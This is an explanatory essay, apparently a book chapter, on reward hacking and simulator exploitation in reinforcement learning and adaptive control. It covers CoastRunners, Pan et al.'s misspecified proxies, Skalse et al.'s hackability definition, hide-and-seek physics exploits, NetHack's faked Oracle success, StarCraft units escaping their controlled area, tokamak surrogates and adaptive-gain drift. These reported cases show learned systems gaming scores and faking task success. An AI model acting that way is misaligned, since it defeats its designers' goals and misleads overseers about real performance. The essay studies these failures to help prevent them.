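When a score leaves out a drawback, everything it does measure is still worth having. Other scores reward things that were never the goal. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers both problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 1975 work by the economist Charles Goodhart.

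*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which concerns systems trained on human preferences, represents a flawed reward as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature that earned approval in the training data. Suppose the weights are 70 and 30 per cent. An option with a quality of 0.9 and a spurious feature of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.66. An option with a quality of 0.6 and a spurious feature of 0.9 gets 0.69, so the optimiser selects it despite its lower quality. Although most of the reward measures true quality, an optimiser that searches widely enough is likely to find options that score highly on the spurious feature.

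The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which players try to finish quickly and ahead of their rivals. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The researchers who trained a program to maximise this score assumed that doing so would also encourage it to complete the race (Broadview Press, *Case Study*, 2025). Instead, the boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly (Google DeepMind, 2020). According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

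When people played, a high score probably was a fair sign of a good race, because they were trying to finish and hit targets on the way. Once a program pursued the score alone, a high score no longer reliably indicated a good race. Adding a missing penalty, as the Lausanne team did, would be an awkward fix here, since the points for targets are themselves the problem.

### Nine flawed scores and more capable policies

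One game cannot show whether better training makes such problems rarer or worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with four simulated tasks: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and a total of nine flawed proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured the same idea differently, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers trained policies on each proxy and evaluated them with the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest.

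For five of the nine proxies, more capable policies did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, part of the decline was abrupt, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour above a certain network size.

In the traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward depended mainly on short journey times, but one proxy used the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 23 metres per second, the average is 23. If it stays put and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.8, even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

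In the epidemic task, the policy raised or lowered restrictions on a simulated population modelled on data from Austin, Texas. The proxy reward included harm to health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored lower on the true reward because the public would have seen strict rules with no visible reason for them.

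In the insulin task, the policy chose a dose every five minutes based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy measured health risk, while the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One visit therefore costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the overall cost of treatment gradually rose with network size.

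The traffic result is the most convincing, since few people would defend a policy that strands drivers. The other two results depend on the researchers' choice of true reward. A patient who can afford the insulin might well consider the larger network's treatment an improvement, and a public health official might think the same of the early restrictions. The researchers also deliberately used flawed proxies, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary engineering goes wrong.

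Other forms of capability besides network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, policies with finer control over a car's acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic policy better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly.

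Pan and colleagues considered whether their proxies were poor measures of the true reward. They compared the proxy and true rewards across 30 simulated runs of each policy and found a clear positive correlation in most cases, even for policies that had already gone wrong. Among the cases they examined, only the average-speed proxy correlated negatively. An engineer who accepted a proxy because it usually rises and falls with the real goal would therefore have accepted most of the harmful ones.

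The abrupt changes are a further difficulty because they were hard to predict from the good results of smaller networks. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On their measure, a perfect detector would score 100 per cent and guessing would score about 50. The best score on the epidemic task was 88 per cent, but each of the three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

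### Why a proxy is almost never safe in every case

Skalse and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked what a proxy would need in order never to mislead. Write J₁(π) for the average return that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its average return under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

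The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, this proxy is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

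Even the safe proxy can score a worse policy higher once the robot may act at random, as policies do during training. A policy that cleans the attic with a probability of 60 per cent and does nothing else earns 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. One that cleans the attic with a probability of 50 per cent and always cleans the kitchen earns only 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

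Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy increases the return on one while decreasing the return on the other. When a policy may use any probabilities, this holds only if the two functions rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Small changes in the probabilities shift those frequencies in any direction that the plant allows. Unless the two reward functions favour exactly the same directions, some small change increases one return and decreases the other. The same is true among policies that already do well on the proxy. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist, but a neural network that sets probabilities is not confined to such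 a list.

The definition is also strict because it counts any harmful exchange, however small, including those that training would never produce. By this standard, all nine of Pan's proxies would almost certainly count as hackable, yet four of them did no harm as the networks grew. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open the question of when a hackable proxy is safe enough in practice.

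*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In the two-actuator example, with custom as the base, the optimiser's choice of 8 units from *b* is reward hacking because it raises the true cost from 100 to 148. Stopping at 6 units would pass, with a true cost of 97, though far better choices are available. This looser standard allows more useful guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theorem under which optimising a reward repaired by its method cannot lead to a policy worse than the reference policy.

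### Writing better rewards

Designers can often fix these problems by writing better rewards. Once the Lausanne physicists had explained the problem, a new constraint fixed it, and the LIGO team added a third score to its reward after seeing policies that were noisy at high frequencies. Felici's slides describe how some trial and error in designing the tokamak reward led to one function that worked for most experiments.

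In both the Lausanne and LIGO cases, however, the correction came after someone saw the unwanted behaviour. Writing the full list in advance is much harder. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts between people, which never cover every circumstance either. People fill the gaps with their understanding of what their community considers wrong, while a learning algorithm has only the reward. The paper therefore treats flawed rewards as a basic condition of the work and not merely as poor engineering. Each constraint also excludes some solutions, including some that the engineers might have liked, which is why Degrave and colleagues kept their reward short.

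Designers have a firm guarantee for one common adjustment, called reward shaping. A program can learn little from a reward given only for success, since its early attempts may never succeed, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress. Google DeepMind treats the rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners as shaping rewards, and these rewards changed the best policy from racing to circling.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be the boat's distance along the course. For each step from state *s* to state *s′*, the program then adds the bonus

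F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount that training already applies to later rewards. Over two steps, starting from s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ² Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the state in between cancels out. The same happens over any number of steps, and the last term either approaches zero as the run gets longer or is zero because the designer sets the final potential to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the attempt began and not on what the policy did. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect how the policies rank. This is one of the few changes to a reward that passes the strict test of Skalse and colleagues.

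Ignoring the small effect of the discount, the boat would gain 30 points by moving from 100 metres to 130 metres along the course and lose them by circling back to 100. CoastRunners instead gave points for each target and deducted none for going back. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any bonus of a different form can change the best policy in some environments, so a designer who uses one needs specific knowledge of the plant to be sure it is harmless.

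The guarantee is only that potential-based bonuses leave the best policy for the original reward unchanged, whether or not that reward was right. With these bonuses, training on the two-actuator task might finish much sooner, but it would still settle on 8 units from *b*, with 128 in wear that nobody had recorded.

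## Exploiting errors in the simulator and quirks of the hardware

Even a complete and correct reward would not guarantee a good controller, because controllers are usually trained in simulation. If the simulator contains a mistake, a policy may earn reward in a way that would not work on the real machine. Training tends to find such mistakes, as does any search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate, because a candidate is more likely to be kept if an error raises its score.

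### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose an engineer has N policies that would perform equally well on the real plant. The simulator's score for each policy includes an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The engineer picks the policy with the highest score. Because the policies are equally good, this is the one with the most positive error.

| Policies compared (N) | Average overrating of the winner | Winner's score if the truth is 100 and σ is 5 |
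|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 108 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 116 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 124 |

The simulator's scores are accurate on average across policies, but they overestimate the performance of the policy the engineer chooses for its high score, and the overestimate grows as the search gets larger. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Real policies differ in quality, so picking the winner of the search is still better than picking at random. If true quality varies half as much as the errors do, the winner among 1,000 policies appears to lead the average by about 3.6σ. About 0.7σ of this lead is real, and the other 2.9σ, or 80 per cent, is error that will disappear on the plant.

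The calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it assumes independent errors and the errors of real policies are correlated. Two policies that differ slightly pass through nearly the same states, so the simulator's errors in scoring them are nearly the same. A million variants of one policy are therefore equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws. If every policy had the same error, the ranking would be correct and the policy with the highest score would be the best one.

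In other respects it understates the problem. Reinforcement learning moves step by step towards higher scores rather than drawing policies at random. When neighbouring policies have similar errors, training can move gradually towards policies whose scores the simulator overestimates more. The errors also vary in size, because a simulator fitted to normal operation is usually less accurate further from those conditions.

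For example, let *x* measure how far a policy departs from normal operation. The plant's true return is 10*x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 5, and the simulator adds an error of 0.1*x*³. At *x* = 1 the error is only 0.1 on a true return of 9, so an engineer who tested the simulator there would probably approve it. But the simulated return always rises with *x*, so training keeps increasing *x*. At *x* = 10 the simulated return is 100, while the true return is 0.

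Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. It often has an outside cause, such as a change in the weather or a worn part. In this example, the policy causes the shift itself by moving to conditions that the simulator represents badly.

### Flaws in hand-written simulators

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. Dharna and colleagues recount that in an early version the space had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the space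 and added a penalty for leaving it.

The teams kept developing new strategies as they competed. After about 110 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking the ramps at the edge of the space so that the seekers could not use them to climb in. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a box moved with the player gripping it.

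The hiders exploited a different flaw. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This flaw came from how the physics software calculated contact between objects, whereas the surfing came from a movement rule that the researchers had chosen without foreseeing what it allowed. The reward was sound in both cases, because a seeker who surfs to the shelter does see the hiders, and a ramp outside the wall can't help anyone climb in.

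The rule that made the surfing possible was in the simulator from the start of training, but for hundreds of millions of games nothing in the players' behaviour pointed to it. A long period without exploits is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can't be exploited.

A change of training method can also expose a flaw that earlier methods missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The program stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the software that checked for success accepted it. The program was credited with success in 40 per cent of games this way. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms tested in the same game had not found this trick.

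The software around a simulator can be as exploitable as the simulated physics. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a research benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, gives each unit in a small army its own learned policy. In an account printed by Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers involved, describes a flawed reward that gave points for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies could regenerate their shields, so the policies let them recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the fight.

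Jakob Foerster describes early experiments without extra rewards of this kind. The return rose steadily, and the researchers assumed that the policies were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area where the policies controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought the battle rather well. The researchers stopped this by changing the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer intervene. The simpler reward, which would have prevented the trick with the shields, did not prevent this one.

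### A simulator learned from data

A surrogate model's predictions can be wrong where it has little training data, and a policy can exploit those errors even though the model has no hand-written rules of physics. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one neural network to compress images from the computer game Doom and a second to predict how the compressed images would change. They then used only those predictions to train a small policy to survive fireballs thrown by monsters.

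In the first experiments, the policy found movements that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the player moved in a way that made it disappear, which cannot happen in the real game. The policy had reached situations unlike those in the training data, and the network's predictions for these situations were wrong in the player's favour. The policy also received the prediction network's internal numbers as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, which makes the engine easier to manipulate.

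A setting called the temperature controlled how much randomness the network put into its predictions. At a temperature of 0.1, which allowed almost none, the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Policies trained at this setting usually earned a perfect score of 2,100 in the model but did worse in the real game than a policy that acted at random. Because the policies met no fireballs in training, they could not learn to dodge them, so this failure required no clever exploit.

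More randomness made exploits harder to find, because a movement that suppressed a fireball in one prediction might not do so in the next. But *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, reports that too much randomness made the simulated game too difficult for the policy to learn anything. The researchers therefore had to tune the temperature by testing the policies in the real game. Engineers working with a real tokamak can't run a hundred such tests for each setting.

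### Surrogates for fusion plasmas

Fusion researchers still have good reasons to use surrogates. Physics simulators of a plasma run slowly, and for some quantities no accurate simulator exists. But the larger machines have records of thousands of past discharges (individual experimental runs of a tokamak).

*From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding et al., 2026) describes how good predictions can fail to produce good control on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. It begins with three earlier observations. A learned model had followed a run for 1,314 steps, and a learned controller had kept the plasma within its permitted limits in a surrogate model of the tokamak. But on the real machine, discharge 10311 drifted after the operators switched from the PID controller to a learned one at 1.6 seconds.

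Shi and colleagues could not tell from one discharge what went wrong, so they set up a comparison using a physics simulator called FGE in place of the machine. The Lausanne team trained its tokamak policies in the same simulator. Shi and colleagues generated four sets of 5,000 simulated discharges, trained a surrogate on each set and then trained a policy in each surrogate. The first set covered a narrow range of conditions. The second varied the physical properties of the plasma, the third varied the target for the plasma current, and the fourth varied both.

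Finally, the team ran each policy in FGE, without adjustment, under six conditions. The policy had to bring the plasma current from 495 kiloamperes to 400, 500 or 600 while holding the plasma's shape, first with standard physics and then with altered physics. A full run lasted 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

| What varied in the surrogate's data | Prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of run completed | Shortest run |
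|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Plasma physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

The surrogate trained on the most varied data had the lowest prediction error, less than half that of the first, but the policy trained in it lost control in one run after only 173 steps. Another surrogate had nearly twice as much error, yet its policy almost finished every run. An engineer who chose between these surrogates by prediction error, the usual test, would have rejected the one whose policy lasted longest.

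More data could also make the surrogate seem more reliable than it was. As the narrow set grew from 500 discharges to 5,000, the surrogate's error on new discharges of the same kind fell from 0.345 to 0.135, but its average error on the other kinds rose from 0.960 to 1.060.

Prediction tests can mislead in this way because they replay the commands of the controller that collected the data. A newly trained policy sends different commands, which lead to states the test never covered. The errors then accumulate through feedback. If the surrogate misplaces the plasma at one step, the policy responds to the wrong position, and its response makes the next prediction less accurate. The cooling engineers had a related problem. Their old controller's records were full of repeated commands, so the networks could not learn from them what other commands would do.

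The team trained only one policy for each case and tested it once under each condition, so the ranking of the last three surrogates depends on a single failed run for each. Only the surrogates in the second and fourth rows received the plasma's physical properties as an input. Every failure in the table occurred with standard physics, while all 12 runs with altered physics succeeded, and the experiments do not identify why. They also cannot show whether the policies exploited the surrogates' errors, as the Doom policy did, or were merely hampered by them. They do show that a low prediction error did not ensure good control, even with a physics simulator in place of the real machine.

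The Lausanne team reduced the risk by penalising its policies for entering conditions that it knew its simulator modelled badly. Degrave and colleagues call this method learned-region avoidance. The team also used it for a hardware fault. When the current in a coil reversed direction and the controller commanded too little voltage, the power supply could stick at zero. The team marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when the current passed through that range.

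Setting a limit works only for weak points that someone has already found, and it prevents engineers from seeing what lies beyond the limit. For example, simulated walking robots usually have to start again when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed that limit. The robot fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground.

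### Physical effects outside the design

Training on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but hardware has physical properties that its design description leaves out, and a search can exploit those too. The best-known examples come from the 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers used evolutionary computation to design electronic circuits and scored each candidate on a physical device instead of calculating how it should behave.

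Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, reported the first famous case in 1996. He gave the search a block of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip, where loading a new design changes how the cells are connected. The search had to find a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Engineers would normally use a clock signal to measure the difference, but Thompson supplied none. After several thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that did the task well.

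According to the design, some of the cells in this circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet when Thompson fixed them at a constant value, the circuit performed worse. They must have influenced their neighbours by some physical route that digital designers ignore, such as the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The design also performed worse when he loaded it onto another part of the chip, because it depended on the properties of the particular piece of silicon where it had evolved.

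Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's evolved radio of 2002, which Dharna and colleagues describe, also depended on the room. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kilohertz. They left out capacitors, the components that normally set the timing, to see how well the search worked without them. The score rewarded a strong output, the right frequency and a steady rhythm. The equipment measured these over 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles of the wave.

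One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency of its output fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was using the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating a wave itself. Some of those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a high score, but the circuit would have had little to amplify in a room without computers.

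Thompson's circuit did the task on that part of that chip, and a user who never moved it might have been satisfied. The radio only appeared to do the task, because the measurement was too short to reveal the difference. Both circuits exploited real effects, whereas the Doom policy exploited a false one. The learned cooling controller that corrected for a faulty sensor also relied on a quirk of its site, and benefited from it. In such cases the engineer needs to know how long the quirk will last, because a replacement sensor or a different chip can end it without warning.

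### Randomised simulators

A common remedy for simulator errors is to train in many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. For each simulated discharge, Degrave and colleagues drew new values for properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, within ranges taken from experimental data. They did not give these values to the policy, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.

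A trick that depends on one error then earns a lower average score. Suppose it gains 50 points in one version of the simulator out of ten and loses 10 in each of the other nine. Training only in the faulty version would encourage the trick, but across all ten versions it loses 4 points on average, so training on all of them discourages it.

However, engineers can vary only what they think to vary. In the hide-and-seek study, Baker and colleagues randomised the room layout and the positions of players and objects, but every version let players push themselves along while standing on a box. They even found that fewer of the successive strategies appeared when they randomised less.

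How engineers vary a quantity also matters. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In their first method, each simulated discharge began at a random temperature and then cooled. One of the resulting controllers ran on the real machine with more heating than in the team's reference discharge. It held the centre of the plasma in place but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. It also produced 15 per cent less total current in the shaping coils.

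The second method used measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied by a random factor that stayed fixed throughout each simulated discharge. Controllers trained this way kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target, and the plasma's centre showed no visible disturbance when the heating changed. The comparison is not strict, because the team also changed the reference discharges and the number of sensors. But it suggests that the first controllers had learned to rely on the plasma cooling down, and that randomising the starting temperature did not prevent this.

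Adding randomness during training can also make a policy worse. Shi and colleagues trained a second set of policies with random disturbances to their commands. These completed only 5 of 24 runs in FGE, compared with 19 of 24 for the policies trained without disturbances. The team tried only one level of disturbance, so a milder one might have helped.

### Several models and a penalty for doubt

Engineers can also train several surrogates from the same records and require a policy to do well in all of them. In the earlier calculation, averaging the scores from 25 surrogates with independent errors would reduce the overrating of the winner among 1,000 policies from 3.2σ to about 0.65σ. But surrogates trained on the same records share many errors. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging 25 surrogates reduces the overrating only to about 2.3σ, and adding more makes almost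 no further difference.

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, used 25 surrogates to train a controller for how fast the plasma in DIII-D rotates at different distances from its centre. They trained the surrogates on records of about 18,000 discharges and picked one at random for each simulated discharge. On the real machine, the controller responded sensibly to changes in the target, but the rotation speed stayed off target by a consistent amount.

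The team attributes this mainly to a difference in measurements. The surrogates had learned from smooth rotation estimates that analysts calculate after a discharge, while the controller had to use noisier real-time estimates. The surrogates also left out actuator delays. All 25 surrogates had both faults, so comparing them with one another could not have revealed either.

Disagreement among surrogates does provide a warning when their errors differ. Some methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the predictions are uncertain:

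penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the policy close to what the records cover, which excludes most false solutions but also most new ones. Sonker and colleagues found that methods with such penalties produced overly conservative policies from their limited data. In simulated versions of three past discharges, the typical error in rotation was 29.5 for a standard method with no penalty, and 33.0 and 84.6 for two methods that penalise uncertain predictions.

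Because the team could not test every method on the tokamak, it calculated this ranking in the same set of surrogates in which the winning method had trained. A policy that exploited errors shared by the surrogates would also have done well, so the ranking is less informative than it looks. The team tested only the winner on the tokamak, and nobody knows how the more cautious policies would have compared with it there.

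### Correction and training on the real plant

Data from the real machine can correct errors that no comparison between models would reveal. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy tested on the tokamak itself. The researchers reconstructed their simulator from measurements of actual discharges. They also added an integral term, like the one in a PID controller, to the learned policy's output to push the plasma back if it settled away from the target.

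The policy controlled the plasma's height in more than ten real discharges and kept it stable the whole time it was running. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically between 1 and 5 millimetres, about the same as the PID controller's, and it used the stabilising coil less. An integral term is well suited to correcting a steady offset like the one at DIII-D. It protects less well against a policy that depends on a false effect for a fraction of a second, because the accumulated error may grow too slowly to matter.

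The makers of the ping-pong arm went further by retraining their surrogate with data from each new policy. This corrects the errors that the last policy exploited, but the next policy may exploit different ones. The engineers therefore have to repeat the process until the predicted and real results agree, and each round requires a trial of a policy that may not work.

Training entirely on the real machine would avoid simulator errors, but few operators of large machines could accept the risk of damage. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 discharges in one recent period at EXL-50U ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma. Uncontrolled vertical movement, which can put severe loads on the machine's structure, caused 77 per cent of these disruptions. These were ordinary experiments, and an untrained policy would fail far more often.

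Training on the plant would also leave the problem of Thompson's chip unsolved, because the policy could come to depend on the peculiarities of one machine as it was during training. Testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures would select against such dependence. That is practical for chips, which are cheap and plentiful, but a tokamak or a large cooling plant is often the only one of its design.

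## Controllers that keep learning, alone and alongside others

A policy fitted to one machine goes out of date as the machine wears or its surroundings change. One answer is to let the controller keep learning while it runs. Engineers have worked on such adaptive controllers since the 1950s. Most of these controllers adjust only a few constants, such as the three in the PID formula, according to a fixed rule.

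A controller that keeps learning while it runs gets its data from the plant's response to its own commands. If it holds the plant very steady, its records become as uninformative as those of the old cooling controller, and the constants can drift a long way while the output looks excellent.

### A gain that never settles

Take a plant whose output *y* should stay at zero:

y′ = (a − k) y + d

Here y′ is the rate at which *y* changes, *a* is the plant's own tendency to run away, *k* is the strength of the correction (the gain), and *d* is a constant disturbance, such as a steady side wind. The engineer does not know *a*, so the controller has to find a suitable gain as it runs. A simple rule raises the gain for as long as there is any error:

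k′ = y²

Without a disturbance this works. The gain rises past *a*, the output decays to zero, and the gain stops rising. With a constant disturbance the output can never reach zero. Once *k* is well above *a*, the output stays close to the value that makes y′ zero, which is d/(k − a). Putting this into the rule for the gain gives

(k − a)′ ≈ d² / (k − a)²

and integrating over time gives (k − a)³ ≈ 3d²t, or

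k − a ≈ (3d²t)^(1/3)

With d = 1, the excess gain rises from 3 at t = 9 to 30 at t = 9,000, and it keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. Over the same period the output falls from 0.33 to 0.03, so the controller would appear to an operator to keep improving.

No gain is too high in these equations, because they leave out the delay found in real plants. Suppose *a* is zero and each correction takes effect 0.1 time units after the measurement. By a standard result, the highest stable gain is then π/(2 × 0.1), or about 15.7. With d = 1, the gain reaches this limit at about t = 1,290, when the output is only 0.06. The loop then starts to oscillate, which makes y² larger, so the rule raises the gain even faster. With a disturbance a tenth as large, the loop still fails, but a hundred times later, at about t = 129,000.

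### Rohrs's simulations

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable. The proofs assumed that engineers knew the plant's structure, including how many separate lags it contained. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. They simulated a plant that behaved mostly like the simple one the algorithm was designed for, but also had a pair of faster, heavily damped modes that the design left out.

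In one run the target was constant and a small sine wave disturbed the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's gains drifted until the loop became unstable. In another run the target was zero and the disturbance was constant, as in the calculation above. The output again settled for a long time, with some error left over, before the loop failed. As in the simple plant, the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output.

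A small influence is enough to cause the drift because, with a constant target, many combinations of gains produce practically the same output. The data therefore provide no correction as the gains move from one combination to another.

Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster way for the loop to become unstable. When the target varied at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which the loop's response lagged by half a cycle, the adaptation reinforced the oscillation instead of damping it. A target that varied at 8 radians per second caused no instability in the same simulated plant. Engineers can avoid targets that cause instability, but they cannot prevent all disturbances, and filtering the measurements did not solve the problem. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs.

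Some adaptive controllers recover from such a failure. If the rule can lower the gains as well as raise them, the violent swings provide the first informative data in a long time, and the gains return to sensible values. The plant then settles until drift causes the next outbreak. Engineers call this cycle bursting. It is hard to test for because a trial that ends during a calm spell will show nothing wrong.

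### Dead zones, leakage and bounds

Three common remedies change the rule that adjusts the gain. A dead zone stops the adaptation when the error is small. Leakage makes the gain decay slowly unless errors keep pushing it up. A bound, which engineers often enforce by a method called projection, keeps the gain within a set range. The table shows the effect of each on the delayed plant above, whose highest stable gain is 15.7, with settings chosen to stop the drift at a gain of 10 when d = 1.

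| Remedy | Gain at which drift stops, d = 1 | Gain at which drift would stop, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone: adapt only when the error exceeds 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Leakage: k′ = y² − 0.001k | 10 | 15.9 |
| Bound: *k* may not exceed 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each remedy reduces accuracy. With d = 1, they all leave a permanent error of 0.1, which the original rule would eventually have reduced. The dead zone also requires a good estimate of the largest disturbance. If the disturbance is twice as strong as the engineer expected, the gain rises toward 20 and passes the stable limit. Leakage also fails in that case, but only narrowly, because its gain grows more slowly with the disturbance.

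Leakage is a remedy for drift, but it can cause bursts of its own when the plant is unstable without control. With *a* = 1 and no disturbance or delay, the plant needs a gain above 1 to be stable. During a quiet period, the gain leaks away. If it has fallen to 0.5 when a trace of noise makes the output start growing, the output peaks at about 0.5 and the gain jumps to about 1.5. The output then dies down and stays quiet until the gain has leaked away again.

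The bound holds in both columns of the table, but the engineer has to know a safe range in advance. A bound of 10 would be useless on a plant with *a* equal to 12, since no permitted gain could stabilise the plant. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a form of projection keeps certain systems robust to dynamics that the model omits. Their result covers linear plants in which sensors measure every part of the state, and many real plants meet neither condition.

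Work on adaptive control continued after Rohrs's verdict. A historical chart from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications after his example to counteract the instabilities, and describes adaptive control as widely used in industry. These modifications limit what the controller can learn, so their safety depends on how well the engineers know the plant.

### The X-15 crash

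Sixteen years before Rohrs's paper, an adaptive controller played a part in a fatal accident involving the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. At its highest altitudes, the tail surfaces had little effect because the air was so thin, but their effect returned rapidly as the plane descended. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the controller's gains. The third had a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains.

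NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, worked. The MH-96 raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then tried to hold the gain near that point. It needed no measurements of air pressure and no precise model of the aircraft. It proved reliable across 65 flights, and NASA judged it superior to the fixed-gain systems for flights outside the atmosphere.

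The method relied on the warning oscillation appearing when it should. The mechanical linkage to the tail had slack, so small movements of the controller's motors did not reach the tail surfaces. No oscillation appeared, and the gain drifted above the safe value until a larger movement took up the slack and the aircraft shook. Engineers reduced this problem before the first flight. Large commands from the pilot could also swamp the signal that the gain adjuster monitored, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. NASA reports that the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

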